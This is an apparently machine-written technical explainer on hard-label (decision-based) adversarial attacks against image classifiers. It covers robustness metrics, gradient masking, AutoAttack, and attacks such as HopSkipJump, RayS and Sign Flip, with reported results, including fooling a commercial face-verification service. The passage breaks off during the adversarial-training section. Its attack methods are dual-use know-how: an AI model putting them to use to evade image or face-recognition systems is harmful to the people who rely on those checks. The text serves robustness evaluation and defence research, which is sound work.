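# Hard-label attacks on adversarially trained and input-transforming image classifiers

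## What a hard-label attacker sees and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Small changes to the picture, often too small for a person to notice, can make the program return a wrong label. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example, and the procedure for finding one an attack. In a hard-label attack, or decision-based attack, the attacker submits pictures and learns only the label the model returns for each.

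Many of the best-known attacks use the network's gradients, which measure how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's output. Some defences make those gradients useless, which can stop a gradient attack even though adversarial examples remain close to the original picture. A hard-label attack doesn't use gradients, so it helps distinguish a robust model from one that only hides its gradients.

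### Pictures, perturbations and budgets

The network receives a picture $x$ as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. Pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels and three channels, so each has 3,072 coordinates. The network computes a raw score $z_i$, called a logit, for each of the $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the predicted label is the class with the largest probability.

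An attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to an image whose true label is $y$. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model outputs any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) used untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 models but gave each ImageNet image a random target. ImageNet has a thousand classes, some so similar that an untargeted attack could succeed through a minor error, such as mistaking a German shepherd for a Doberman.

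The size of a perturbation $\delta$ can be measured by its L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any one coordinate, $\max_i |\delta_i|$, or by its L2 norm, which is its Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. The perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, is the largest size the attacker may use. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defences by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, sets $\epsilon$ to 8/255 for L-infinity and 0.5 for L2 on CIFAR-10, and to 4/255 for L-infinity on ImageNet. Many papers write 8/255 as 0.031. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, an L-infinity budget of 0.3 is common.

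Perturbation sizes in L2 and L-infinity are not directly comparable. A perturbation that changes all 3,072 coordinates by only 8/255 has an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual L2 budget. An attack that keeps L2 length short may make large changes to a few coordinates and so exceed an L-infinity limit. *RayS* (Chen and Gu, 2020) gives this mismatch as a reason why earlier hard-label attacks, mostly designed for L2, did poorly under L-infinity budgets. Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that neither norm perfectly measures how similar two pictures look to a person, but they rely on earlier work that treats such norms as reasonable approximations. The tests need only that the true label stay the same, and the usual budgets are small enough that it should.

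### What one query reveals

Suppose a network gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.62 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog", and an attacker wants to know whether lightening a small patch would help fool the network.

A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute the gradient, which answers the question for all 3,072 coordinates at once. A score-based attacker, who receives probabilities or logits but has no weights, must submit the lightened picture. If "cat" comes back at 0.61, the patch helped a little. A hard-label attacker submits the same picture and gets "cat", exactly as before. The query was wasted, unless the picture happened to lie next to the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. In an untargeted attack each answer carries at most one bit: still right, or now wrong. (Terms vary in the literature. Chen and Gu, for instance, reserve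 "black-box" for score-based attacks, while other authors use it for every attack without access to the weights.)

Deployed systems differ in how much output they return. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks, gives the example of a face-recognition tool that returns only "match" or "mismatch", which is pure hard-label access. Google's Cloud Vision service has tens of thousands of possible labels and returns scores for a few of the most likely. Rate limits, fees and the risk of raising suspicion also limit the number of queries an attacker can make, so papers report a query budget per image along with $\epsilon$.

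More information makes an attack stronger only if the attack is designed to exploit it. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading score-based attack to services that return the top label with its confidence. In targeted attacks with 100,000 queries per image, their adaptation mostly did worse than an existing hard-label attack that ignores the confidence.

### PGD and its loss functions

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the yardstick for defences. The attacker picks a loss $L$, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse, and repeats one update:

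$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows which way to move each coordinate to raise the loss. PGD keeps only the signs and moves every coordinate by the same step $\alpha$. The projection $\Pi$ then clips each coordinate to within $\epsilon$ of its original value, and to between 0 and 1 so the result is still a valid image. Chen and Gu used $\alpha = 0.007$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, so a coordinate that keeps moving in the same direction reaches the $\epsilon$ limit at the fifth step.

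The attacker usually starts from a random point within the budget and may restart several times. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures and found that the final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture depends on the gradients being useful to the attacker.

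A good deal depends on the loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the same quantity that training minimises:

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is $(p_y - 1)\nabla z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla z_i$. When the network is very confident in class $y$, $p_y$ is close to 1 and the other probabilities are close to 0, so every term nearly vanishes. For example, if the logits are 20 for "cat", 5 for "dog" and 0 for eight other classes, the probability of "cat" is about 0.9999997, and no coefficient in the gradient exceeds about $3 \times 10^{-7}$ in magnitude. PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so a small gradient alone does no harm. But with somewhat larger logits, the computer rounds the gradient to zero, which leaves PGD no direction to step in.

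The margin loss, or Carlini-Wagner loss, avoids the probabilities:

$$\mathrm{CW} = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

In the example, the margin equals −15. It becomes positive exactly when a wrong class scores higher than the right one, and its gradient does not shrink as the classifier becomes more confident. Carlini and Wagner compared losses of both kinds on MNIST, using attacks that searched for the smallest perturbation leading to a randomly chosen wrong class. With projected gradient descent, the perturbations had a mean L2 length of 4.11 for cross-entropy and 3.41 for the margin.

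*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) describes a published CIFAR-10 defence with logits so large that almost every coordinate of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. PGD barely reduced the defence's accuracy. Dividing the logits by a constant, which changes no predicted label, made the attack work.

### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

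That defence is a case of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are useless to an attacker although adversarial examples still exist close to its inputs. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced the term in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) for models that do "not have useful gradients". They got past such defences with adversarial examples built on their own substitute model.

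A staircase shows the effect in one dimension. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, places in front of a network the function

$$h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx \rceil}{c}$$

which rounds its input up to the next of $c$ levels. Let $c = 10$, let the input be a single brightness value, and let the classifier behind the staircase answer "dark" up to 0.5 and "light" above. An input of 0.47 rounds up to 0.5, so the label is "dark". The slope of the staircase at 0.47 is zero, as it is everywhere except at the jumps. PGD started there computes a gradient of zero and never moves, however many steps it takes. Yet any input just above 0.50 rounds up to 0.6 and comes out "light", so an adversarial example lies barely 0.03 away.

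A hard-label attacker can easily find the boundary between "dark" and "light" by bisection. If the label is "dark" at 0.47 and "light" at 0.57, the attacker tries the midpoint, 0.52 ("light"), then 0.495 ("dark"), and closes in on 0.50. The predicted label is already a step function of the input, so an attack designed for labels loses little effectiveness when a defence adds more steps.

Goodfellow's version with 255 levels changes a model only by rounding its input to 8 bits. Gradients can also be masked without a staircase if they are too small, too noisy or wrong in direction, and a defender may cause any of these problems unintentionally. Athalye and colleagues list several symptoms of masking. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. In the staircase example, with a budget of 0.05, one random guess in five lands on "light". Other symptoms are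 that a larger budget brings no more successes, that an unlimited budget falls short of complete success, and that attacks without gradients beat attacks with them. The last should not happen, since a white-box attacker can run every hard-label attack too. White-box attackers can overcome masking with an adaptive attack, which is designed for the particular defence. For example, an attacker who knows about the staircase can ignore it when computing gradients.

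Designing an attack for each defence takes skill, and results then depend on who does the testing. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a fixed minimum test. It combines four attacks:

- PGD on cross-entropy with an automatic step size, which starts at $2\epsilon$ and halves when progress stalls;
- the same procedure on a margin divided by the gap between the largest and (roughly) the third-largest logit, so that rescaling the logits has no effect, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
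- FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, also aimed at nine classes;
- Square Attack, a score-based random search with 5,000 queries.

AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Its gradient attacks run for 100 iterations each. AutoAttack measured lower robustness than the original papers had reported for all but one of 49 models without random components, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points for 13 of them. Combining the attacks matters because three of the four, run alone, each fell short of the best result by at least 59 points on at least one model.

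AutoAttack contains no hard-label attack. RobustBench, which uses AutoAttack as its standard test, also excludes models whose gradients are generally zero, such as those that quantise their inputs. Croce and colleagues argue that gradient-free attacks perform worse than gradient-based ones and that adaptive attacks are hard to standardise.

### Robust accuracy and attack success rate

Papers report the outcome in two ways. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of initially correct images that the attack turns into errors. If $C$ is the accuracy on unaltered images (clean accuracy) and $R$ the robust accuracy on the same images, then

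$$\text{success rate} = 1 - \frac{R}{C}$$

Robust accuracy and attack success rate can rank models differently. Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy. The attack succeeds on 50% of the images the model originally classified correctly. A second model with 80% clean and 44% robust accuracy has slightly lower robust accuracy, but the attack succeeds on only 45% of the images it originally classified correctly.

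Query counts can also be misleading because researchers usually average them over successful attacks only. A weak attack that breaks only the easiest images can therefore appear to need few queries. In Chen and Gu's MNIST test, one hard-label attack averaged 3,261 queries and broke 20.9% of the images, while another averaged 3,784 queries and broke 62.8%.

The robust accuracy measured with any attack is only an upper bound on the true value. An image counts as robust if no perturbation within the budget changes its label to a wrong one. A single adversarial example proves that an image is not robust, but a failed search leaves open whether a better search would have succeeded. Checking every perturbation is infeasible. Croce and colleagues note that for L-infinity budgets the exact computation is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Certified methods prove lower bounds, but these are often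 far below the robust accuracy measured with attacks. The gap between an attack's figure and the true value is therefore unknown, and it can be large when gradients are masked. Because every attack gives an upper bound, the lower of two robust accuracies measured on the same images with the same budget is the better estimate.

Many tests use 1,000 images, so a measured rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from sampling noise. A gap of one or two points between results from different samples is too small to interpret.

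### Fixed budgets and shortest distances

PGD and Square Attack maximise a loss within a fixed budget, $\|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $x$ is the original picture and $x'$ is the altered one. FAB and the original Carlini-Wagner attack instead look for the smallest change $\delta$ to the picture that changes the label, and the tester checks afterwards whether $\delta$ fits the budget.

Most hard-label attacks also minimise distance, because nearly every image within a small perturbation budget returns the original label, which leaves the attacker no gradient to follow. But the attacker can measure the distance to the decision boundary along a chosen direction using labels alone. Once the attacker has found a wrong label along that direction, halving the interval ten times locates a boundary crossing to within a thousandth of the starting range. The attacker can then compare directions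 and keep the one with the shorter distance.

Chen and Gu summarise such results with the average decision boundary distance (ADBD), which is the mean L-infinity distance from all test images to their nearest decision boundaries. The older average distortion covers only successful adversarial examples. Suppose an attack with a budget of 0.031 finds boundaries at distances of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.09 from three images. It succeeds on the first two, so the average distortion is 0.015, while the ADBD is 0.04. Fixed-budget attacks have no ADBD, because they return no distance for the images they fail to break. Their average distortion is also uninformative, since it is nearly always close to $\epsilon$.

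In practice the ADBD is also an upper bound, and sometimes a loose one. Chen and Gu measured values of 0.202, 0.060 and 0.038 with three hard-label attacks on the same CIFAR-10 model. The ADBD also cannot replace robust accuracy, because a few images far from any boundary raise the mean without making the others safer. In the same experiments, three defences had almost identical distances, between 0.029 and 0.031, but robust accuracies from 42.5% to 46.9%.

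## How hard-label attacks search for an adversarial example

Hard-label attacks usually start from an image that the classifier already labels differently from the original, even if the two look nothing alike. They then move this image closer to the original while keeping the label different. An untargeted attack can start from random noise or a photograph of something else, while a targeted attack needs an image from the target class. The attacker can stop at any time and keep the closest adversarial example found so far.

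The difficulty is choosing which image to submit next. The Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT work close to the decision boundary, where queries are informative. RayS and the Sign Flip Attack search over sign vectors, which record whether a perturbation raises or lowers each coordinate.

### The Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first effective hard-label attack on large networks that classify photographs. The untargeted version draws every pixel at random until the network returns a wrong label. From there it takes a random walk, and each step has two parts:

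1. The attack moves the picture a little in a random direction, and adjusts the move so that the distance to the original stays the same. The picture slides along the surface of a sphere with the original at its centre.
2. If the label is still wrong, the attack moves the picture slightly inwards, towards the original. If the label is wrong there too, it keeps the new picture. Otherwise it goes back to the old one.

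The attack adjusts its step sizes according to how often steps succeed. A smooth boundary is nearly flat over short distances, so a short sideways step from a point on it lands on each side about half the time. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the boundary curves noticeably over that distance and the attack shortens its steps. If half or more succeed, it lengthens them. It adjusts the inward step in the same way and stops when that step is close to zero.

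Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack on 250 ImageNet pictures and ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network. Its median squared L2 distance per coordinate was $1.0 \times 10^{-7}$. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack reached $2.2 \times 10^{-7}$, and DeepFool, a white-box attack that treats the network as locally linear and steps to the nearest boundary, reached $0.75 \times 10^{-7}$. Using only labels, the Boundary Attack got about as close as the gradient-based attacks did, but it needed far more predictions, about 1.2 million per picture. Carlini-Wagner needed 16,000 predictions and as many gradients, and DeepFool needed 7 predictions and 37 gradients.

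Dong, Su and colleagues (2019) presented the evolutionary attack in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*. Like the Boundary Attack, it adds random noise to the current picture and keeps the result if it is better, but it chooses the noise more carefully. It adapts the noise to the local geometry of the search directions and searches in fewer dimensions than the picture has. According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (2020), the noise is also biased towards the original picture, and the attack's performance depends heavily on the strength of that bias.

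### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack uses rejected steps only to tune its step sizes. But each rejected step also shows which side of the boundary a point lies on, which helps to determine which way the boundary faces. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses the accepted and rejected points together to estimate the boundary's normal, the direction perpendicular to it.

Suppose an image has two coordinates and sits on a vertical boundary, with wrong labels to the right. The attacker probes four nearby points in the directions (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The attacker adds the directions of the two probes that return a wrong label and subtracts the directions of the two that return the original label. The total is (4, 0), which points right, perpendicular to the boundary.

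HopSkipJump does the same with random directions in thousands of dimensions. Let $x_t$ be the boundary picture in round $t$, let $u_1, \dots, u_B$ be random directions of length 1, and let $\phi$ be $+1$ for a picture with a wrong label and $-1$ for a picture with the original label. The estimate is

$$v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + r u_b)\, u_b$$

where $r$ is the length of each probe. Each round then goes as follows:

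1. A binary search between the original and the current adversarial example finds a picture $x_t$ very close to the boundary, on the wrong-label side.
2. The attack sends out $B$ probes and computes $v$. It uses 100 probes in the first round and $100\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$, because the estimate has to become more precise as the search closes in.
3. It moves from $x_t$ along $v$, away from the boundary and deeper into the wrong-label region. The first step it tries equals the current distance from the original divided by $\sqrt{t}$, and it halves the step until the label there is wrong.

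The next binary search starts from this new picture and usually finds a boundary point closer to the original. On ImageNet, the attack can run about 25 such rounds within 10,000 queries.

Long probes make the estimated direction less accurate because the boundary curves between them. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright prove that the possible error grows with $r^2 d^2$, where $r$ is the probe length and $d$ is the number of coordinates, so they set $r$ to the current distance divided by $d$. They also subtract the average of the $\phi$ values from each one before adding up the directions. The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one label turns up more often than the other, and the subtraction reduces the random error this causes.

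For L-infinity budgets, the attack uses only the signs of $v$ and moves every coordinate by the same amount. It then returns to the boundary by clipping each coordinate to a narrower and narrower range around its original value, instead of moving back along a straight line.

Chen, Jordan and Wainwright found that HopSkipJump reached a median L-infinity distance of 0.023 after 1,000 queries on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The Boundary Attack was at 0.127 after the same number of queries and needed about 20,000 to reach 0.019. Brendel and colleagues designed the Boundary Attack for L2, so an L-infinity comparison puts it at a disadvantage. But HopSkipJump was also well ahead in L2 after 1,000 queries, with a median distance of 0.56 against 2.78.

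### Sign-OPT

A direction can also be the thing to optimise. For any direction $\theta$ leading away from the original picture $x$, let $g(\theta)$ be the distance at which the label first changes:

$$g(\theta) = \min\left\{\lambda > 0 : f\left(x + \lambda \frac{\theta}{\|\theta\|_2}\right) \neq y\right\}$$

Here $f$ is the predicted label and $y$ the true one. The predicted label changes abruptly, but the distance $g$ usually changes smoothly with direction, so an attacker who knows its slope can find a direction with a shorter distance. The OPT attack of 2019 measured the slope by comparing $g$ in two neighbouring directions, but each value of $g$ required a binary search of tens of queries, and attacking one image could take 20,000 queries or more.

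Cheng, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Sign-OPT*, measure only whether the distance grows or shrinks, which takes a single query. Suppose the boundary lies at a distance of 2.0 along $\theta$. The attacker turns the direction slightly and submits the picture at a distance of 2.0 along the new direction. If the label is wrong, that picture is already past the boundary, so the boundary is less than 2.0 away and the turn was a good one. If the label is right, the attacker takes the boundary to be farther away. The attack tries $Q = 200$ random turns $u_q$, each scaled by a small number $\beta$, and combines the answers:

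$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q} \mathrm{sign}\big(g(\theta + \beta u_q) - g(\theta)\big)\, u_q$$

It then moves $\theta$ in the opposite direction, $-\hat{g}$, and pays for one proper binary search to measure the new distance.

HopSkipJump and Sign-OPT both add or subtract random directions according to the label each probe receives. HopSkipJump's probes surround a point on the boundary, while Sign-OPT's probes all lie at the same distance from the original image. Cheng and colleagues compared the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10 under L2 and found that they needed similar numbers of queries. HopSkipJump was slightly faster at first, and Sign-OPT sometimes ended with a smaller perturbation.

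Sign-OPT provably converges if $g$ is smooth enough. The bound on the remaining slope after $T$ rounds is proportional to $\sqrt{d}/\sqrt{T} + d/\sqrt{Q}$, so it gets weaker as pictures get larger. Sign-OPT did much better on real pictures than this loose bound suggests. With an L2 budget of 3.0 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, it succeeded on 50% of 100 pictures after 30,000 queries and on 90% after 160,000. After 160,000 queries, the Boundary Attack reached 41.6% and OPT reached 34%. The white-box Carlini-Wagner attack reached 80%, so for at least some pictures it did not find the smallest perturbation.

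### Why the corners are good places to search

All the images within an L-infinity budget $\epsilon$ of the original form a cube in $d$ dimensions. At a corner, every coordinate has changed by exactly $\epsilon$, up or down, so each corner corresponds to one sign vector.

For small changes, the loss is roughly linear:

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i a_i \delta_i$$

where $a_i$ is the gradient for coordinate $i$. Each term is largest when $\delta_i$ has the same sign as $a_i$ and the full size $\epsilon$. Take a gradient of (0.5, −0.1, 0.02) and a budget of 0.03. The best perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, 0.03), which raises the loss by 0.0186. Changing the third coordinate by less than 0.03 would save nothing, because an L-infinity budget counts only the largest change. Under an L2 budget all the coordinates share one total, so the attacker should spend most of it on the first coordinate.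 An attack designed for L2 has to find out how much to change each coordinate, while an L-infinity attack can get far with the signs alone.

Networks are not linear, so the best perturbation need not be exactly at a corner. But Chen and Gu cite an earlier finding that PGD's adversarial examples mostly lie at corners. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared random guesses on CIFAR-10 in *Boosting Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Random Sign Flip*, the 2020 paper that introduced the Sign Flip Attack. Guessing at corners succeeded for 43.0% of pictures, compared with 18.2% for guessing anywhere inside the cube. Part of that gap arises because corner perturbations are longer. A corner's L2 length is $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$, while a point drawn uniformly from inside the cube typically has about 58% of that length.

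The cube has $2^d$ corners, far too many to try, but the attacker doesn't need to find a particular one because a great many of them give adversarial examples. Chen, Zhang and colleagues produced 100 adversarial perturbations for each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures by running PGD from random starting points, then compared the perturbations' signs. For more than 80% of the pictures, no two of the 100 sign vectors agreed on more than 55% of the coordinates, while two unrelated sign vectors would agree on about 50%.

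### RayS: flipping blocks of signs

RayS starts with a plus sign for every coordinate and sets its best known distance to infinity. It then changes the sign vector one block at a time:

1. It flips all the signs in one block.
2. It submits the picture at the best known distance along the new direction. Chen and Gu call this the fast check. If the label is still right, the attack discards the flip after a single query.
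3. If the label is wrong, the boundary must be closer along this direction. A binary search between zero and the best known distance finds it, and the attack keeps the flip along with the new, shorter distance.

The first stage treats the whole picture as one block, the second cuts it into two, the third into four, and so on. Large blocks help early because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, so flipping one block can correct many signs at once. Once each block contains a single coordinate, the search can in principle continue until no individual flip would shorten the distance. The result is a local optimum, and changing several signs together may still give a better sign vector.

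On CIFAR-10, RayS needs about 7,200 fast checks to go through all its stages once. On ImageNet pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, a budget of 10,000 queries runs out while each block still contains about 18 coordinates, even without counting the binary searches. RayS therefore relies heavily on the assumption that neighbouring coordinates share the same sign when it attacks large pictures.

Distances along different sign vectors are simple to compare because all sign vectors have the same L2 length, $\sqrt{d}$, so a shorter distance in L2 is also shorter in L-infinity. RayS needs no step size or probe length, and its only setting is the query budget.

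The binary search in Chen and Gu's printed pseudocode has its two branches the wrong way round. The version that works is:

- if the label at the midpoint is still right, the boundary is farther out, so the midpoint becomes the new start of the interval;
- if the label at the midpoint is wrong, the boundary is closer in, so the midpoint becomes the new end.

Suppose the best distance is 0.08 and the boundary along the new direction is at 0.055. The correct search tests 0.04 (right label), 0.06 (wrong) and 0.05 (right), closing in on 0.055. The search as printed would go on to test between 0 and 0.04 after finding the right label at 0.04. It would keep finding right labels and end near zero, returning a tiny perturbation that does not fool the classifier.

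### Sign Flip: shrinking and flipping at random

The Sign Flip Attack starts with an image of another class, uses binary search to move it towards the original, and then repeats two steps that take one query each. It doesn't work through the signs in order.

The first step shrinks the perturbation. The attack randomly adds or subtracts a small amount $\alpha$ at each coordinate, then clips the perturbation to a cube whose half-width is smaller by $\alpha$. The starting value of $\alpha$ is 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the smaller perturbation.

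Shrinking the perturbation brings the picture closer to the original, which the network classifies correctly. This nearly always makes the true class more probable, so the next shrink is more likely to fail. To compensate, the attack flips the signs of about 0.1% of the perturbation's coordinates at random (three in a CIFAR-10 picture). Flipping leaves the perturbation's L-infinity size unchanged, and the attack keeps the flips if the label is still wrong.

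The attack adjusts $\alpha$ and the flip rate every ten rounds. It raises them when more than 70% of recent attempts succeeded and lowers them when fewer than 30% did. After each successful flip, it also makes the flipped coordinates slightly less likely to flip again.

Random flips can work because the probability of a wrong class tends to rise as the signs agree more closely with those of a strong adversarial perturbation. Suppose that $m$ of the current $d$ signs disagree with such a perturbation and the attack flips $k$ of them at random. The agreement improves if more than half of the flipped signs were wrong before, which happens with probability

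$$P = \frac{\sum_{i=\lceil (k+1)/2 \rceil}^{k} \binom{m}{i}\binom{d-m}{k-i}}{\binom{d}{k}}$$

If $k = 3$ and 40% of the signs are wrong, the chance that exactly two of the three flipped signs were wrong is about $3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 = 0.288$. The chance that all three were wrong is about $0.4^3 = 0.064$. These sum to 0.352, so the flips improve the match about 35% of the time and worsen it about 65% of the time.

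When 40% of the signs are wrong, three flips correct 1.2 signs and spoil 1.8 on average. The attack can still make progress because it queries the network after each flip and discards flips that bring back the right label, which harmful flips are more likely to do. It flips so few signs because flipping 151 at once, or 0.1% of those in a full-size ImageNet picture, would improve the match less than 1% of the time.

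Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tracked the match during real attacks and saw it rise steadily. But they built the strong perturbation by running PGD from the attack's final result. An attack naturally comes to resemble its own end point, so the rise is weak evidence for the explanation. Removing the flips gave much stronger evidence, because success on CIFAR-10 then fell from 95.4% to 9.1% in untargeted attacks and from 99.4% to 0.2% in targeted ones.

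For ImageNet, the attack chooses its changes on a 112 by 112 pixel grid and enlarges them to full size. On ResNet-50, this lowered the median number of queries from 1,570 to 1,288. The attack still worked without this step, with a success rate of 96.9% compared with 98.2%.

### Results on undefended models in 2020

In 2020, two groups tested their attacks on undefended models with different query budgets. The table gives their untargeted success rates under L-infinity. The columns with 10,000 queries come from Chen and Gu, and those with 2,000 or 20,000 queries come from Chen, Zhang and colleagues. Inception-v3 is another standard ImageNet network.

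| Attack | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031, 2,000 queries | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.031, 10,000 queries | ResNet-50, ε = 0.031, 20,000 queries | ResNet-50, ε = 0.05, 10,000 queries | Inception-v3, ε = 0.031, 20,000 queries | Inception-v3, ε = 0.05, 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary Attack | 40.2% | – | 55.5% | – | 45.3% | – |
| Evolutionary attack | 19.4% | – | 65.7% | – | 59.4% | – |
| OPT | – | 31.0% | – | 14.2% | – | 21.9% |
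| Sign-OPT | 19.7% | 60.1% | 31.8% | 36.0% | 25.0% | 39.9% |
| HopSkipJump | 87.1% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 19.9% | 19.4% | 23.7% |
| RayS | – | 99.8% | – | 99.8% | – | 98.9% |
| Sign Flip | 95.4% | – | 98.2% | – | 92.1% | – |

The sign-vector attacks performed best in every column. RayS fooled the models on almost every image, as PGD did with full access to the same models. RayS needed a median of only 296 queries on ResNet-50. Sign Flip needed a median of 1,288, but its smaller perturbation budget made the task harder, so the two figures don't show which attack is more efficient.

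The low scores near the top of the table are weaker evidence about the ideas behind those attacks, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack in their original L2 versions but judged them by L-infinity distance. Sign-OPT was also designed for L2, and Chen and Gu note that their figures don't contradict the good L2 results its authors reported.

The methods differed more in targeted attacks on ImageNet. With 100,000 queries and $\epsilon = 0.031$ on ResNet-50, Sign Flip succeeded on 99.3% of 200 pictures, HopSkipJump on 84.5% and the Boundary Attack on 11.4%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues also attacked Tencent's commercial face-verification service, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 5,000 queries for each pair of photographs. Sign Flip changed the service's decision for nine pairs out of ten, the evolutionary attack for five and HopSkipJump for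 two.

### Two very different scores for HopSkipJump

HopSkipJump scored 19.9% on ResNet-50 in one paper and 96.1% in the other. Chen and Gu allowed larger perturbations, which should have made the attack easier, but only half as many queries.

The query budget can't explain the difference. When Chen, Jordan and Wainwright tested their own attack on an ImageNet ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance was 0.057 after 1,000 queries, 0.017 after 5,000 and 0.007 after 20,000. More than half of their images were therefore well within a distance limit of 0.05 after 5,000 queries, half the number Chen and Gu allowed. They tested only 100 images from ten classes, but their results are consistent with the 96.1% that Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured on ResNet-50 and not with the 19.9%.

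Chen and Gu concluded that HopSkipJump handles the most vulnerable images efficiently but struggles with the rest. This problem appeared only on large images, and they measured a 99.7% success rate for the attack on CIFAR-10. The problem also appeared once in the Sign Flip paper, where HopSkipJump succeeded on 96% to 98% of images for three ImageNet networks but on only 19.4% for Inception-v3. In targeted attacks, its success rate was around 80% on the other three networks and zero on Inception-v3. The success rates of the Boundary Attack and the evolutionary attack fell far less on Inception-v3. Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 by 299 pixels, while the other three networks take 224 by 224.

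The cause of the failures is unconfirmed, but rounding is one possibility. HopSkipJump shortens its probes as pictures get larger. When the L-infinity distance is 0.05 on a 224-by-224 picture, the formula gives a probe length of about $3 \times 10^{-7}$, which changes each of the 150,528 coordinates by roughly $10^{-9}$. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic can't represent a change that small to a pixel of medium brightness, so most of the probe would be lost and the labels would carry little information about the boundary. Larger pictures would make the problem worse. But Chen, Jordan and Wainwright published this formula and got good results at 224 by 224, so rounding could explain the failures only together with some difference in the code, such as its numerical precision or a scaling constant.

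A baseline score depends on the attack's implementation and settings as well as on the attack itself. A reader can guard against a faulty baseline by comparing it with the results in the attack's original paper for the same kind of model. Here, the comparison does not affect RayS's 99.8% result, but it casts serious doubt on the 80-point lead over HopSkipJump.

### Later attacks and newer networks

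Running every attack in the same code removes some of these differences. Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) did this in *BlackboxBench* for 29 score-based and hard-label attacks. They found that success rates rose and query counts fell among the hard-label attacks from 2017 to 2022.

Among the hard-label attacks ranked on an ImageNet ResNet-50, CISA had the highest success rate and the lowest average number of queries in both targeted and untargeted attacks, under both L2 and L-infinity. CISA adds a surrogate, a second network that the attacker controls completely. It uses the surrogate's gradients to estimate where to search and the target's labels to refine that estimate. The attacker still sees only labels from the target, but needs a surrogate that behaves similarly, so part of CISA's advantage comes from extra knowledge rather than from better use of each label.

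In BlackboxBench's ranking, RayS remained the best hard-label attack based on random search, for both targeted and untargeted attacks. The benchmark covers attacks published up to 2023, so it doesn't show which attack has performed best since then.

Zheng and colleagues also found that ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, which uses the transformer design common in language models, resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19 did. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries. The near-perfect scores of 2020 come from the older kind of network, so an attacker with the same query budget should expect to succeed on fewer images against the newer ones.

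## Adversarial training and TRADES

On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, RayS finds an adversarial example for almost every image. Adversarial training is the best-known way to make such examples harder to find. It trains the network on adversarial versions of its training images and leaves the network's design unchanged. TRADES is a variant that lets the developer choose how much accuracy on unaltered images to give up for robustness. Neither defence puts a staircase or any other gradient-hiding component in front of the network, so testing on them shows how close a hard-label attack can come to matching a white-box attack with usable gradients.

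### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average cross-entropy on the training images small. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, minimises the average of the worst cross-entropy within the perturbation budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{CE}(x', y)\right]$$

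Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images $x$ with labels $y$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the defender's. Training approximates the inner maximum with PGD, and each update has three steps:

1. PGD attacks a batch of training images, using the network's current weights.
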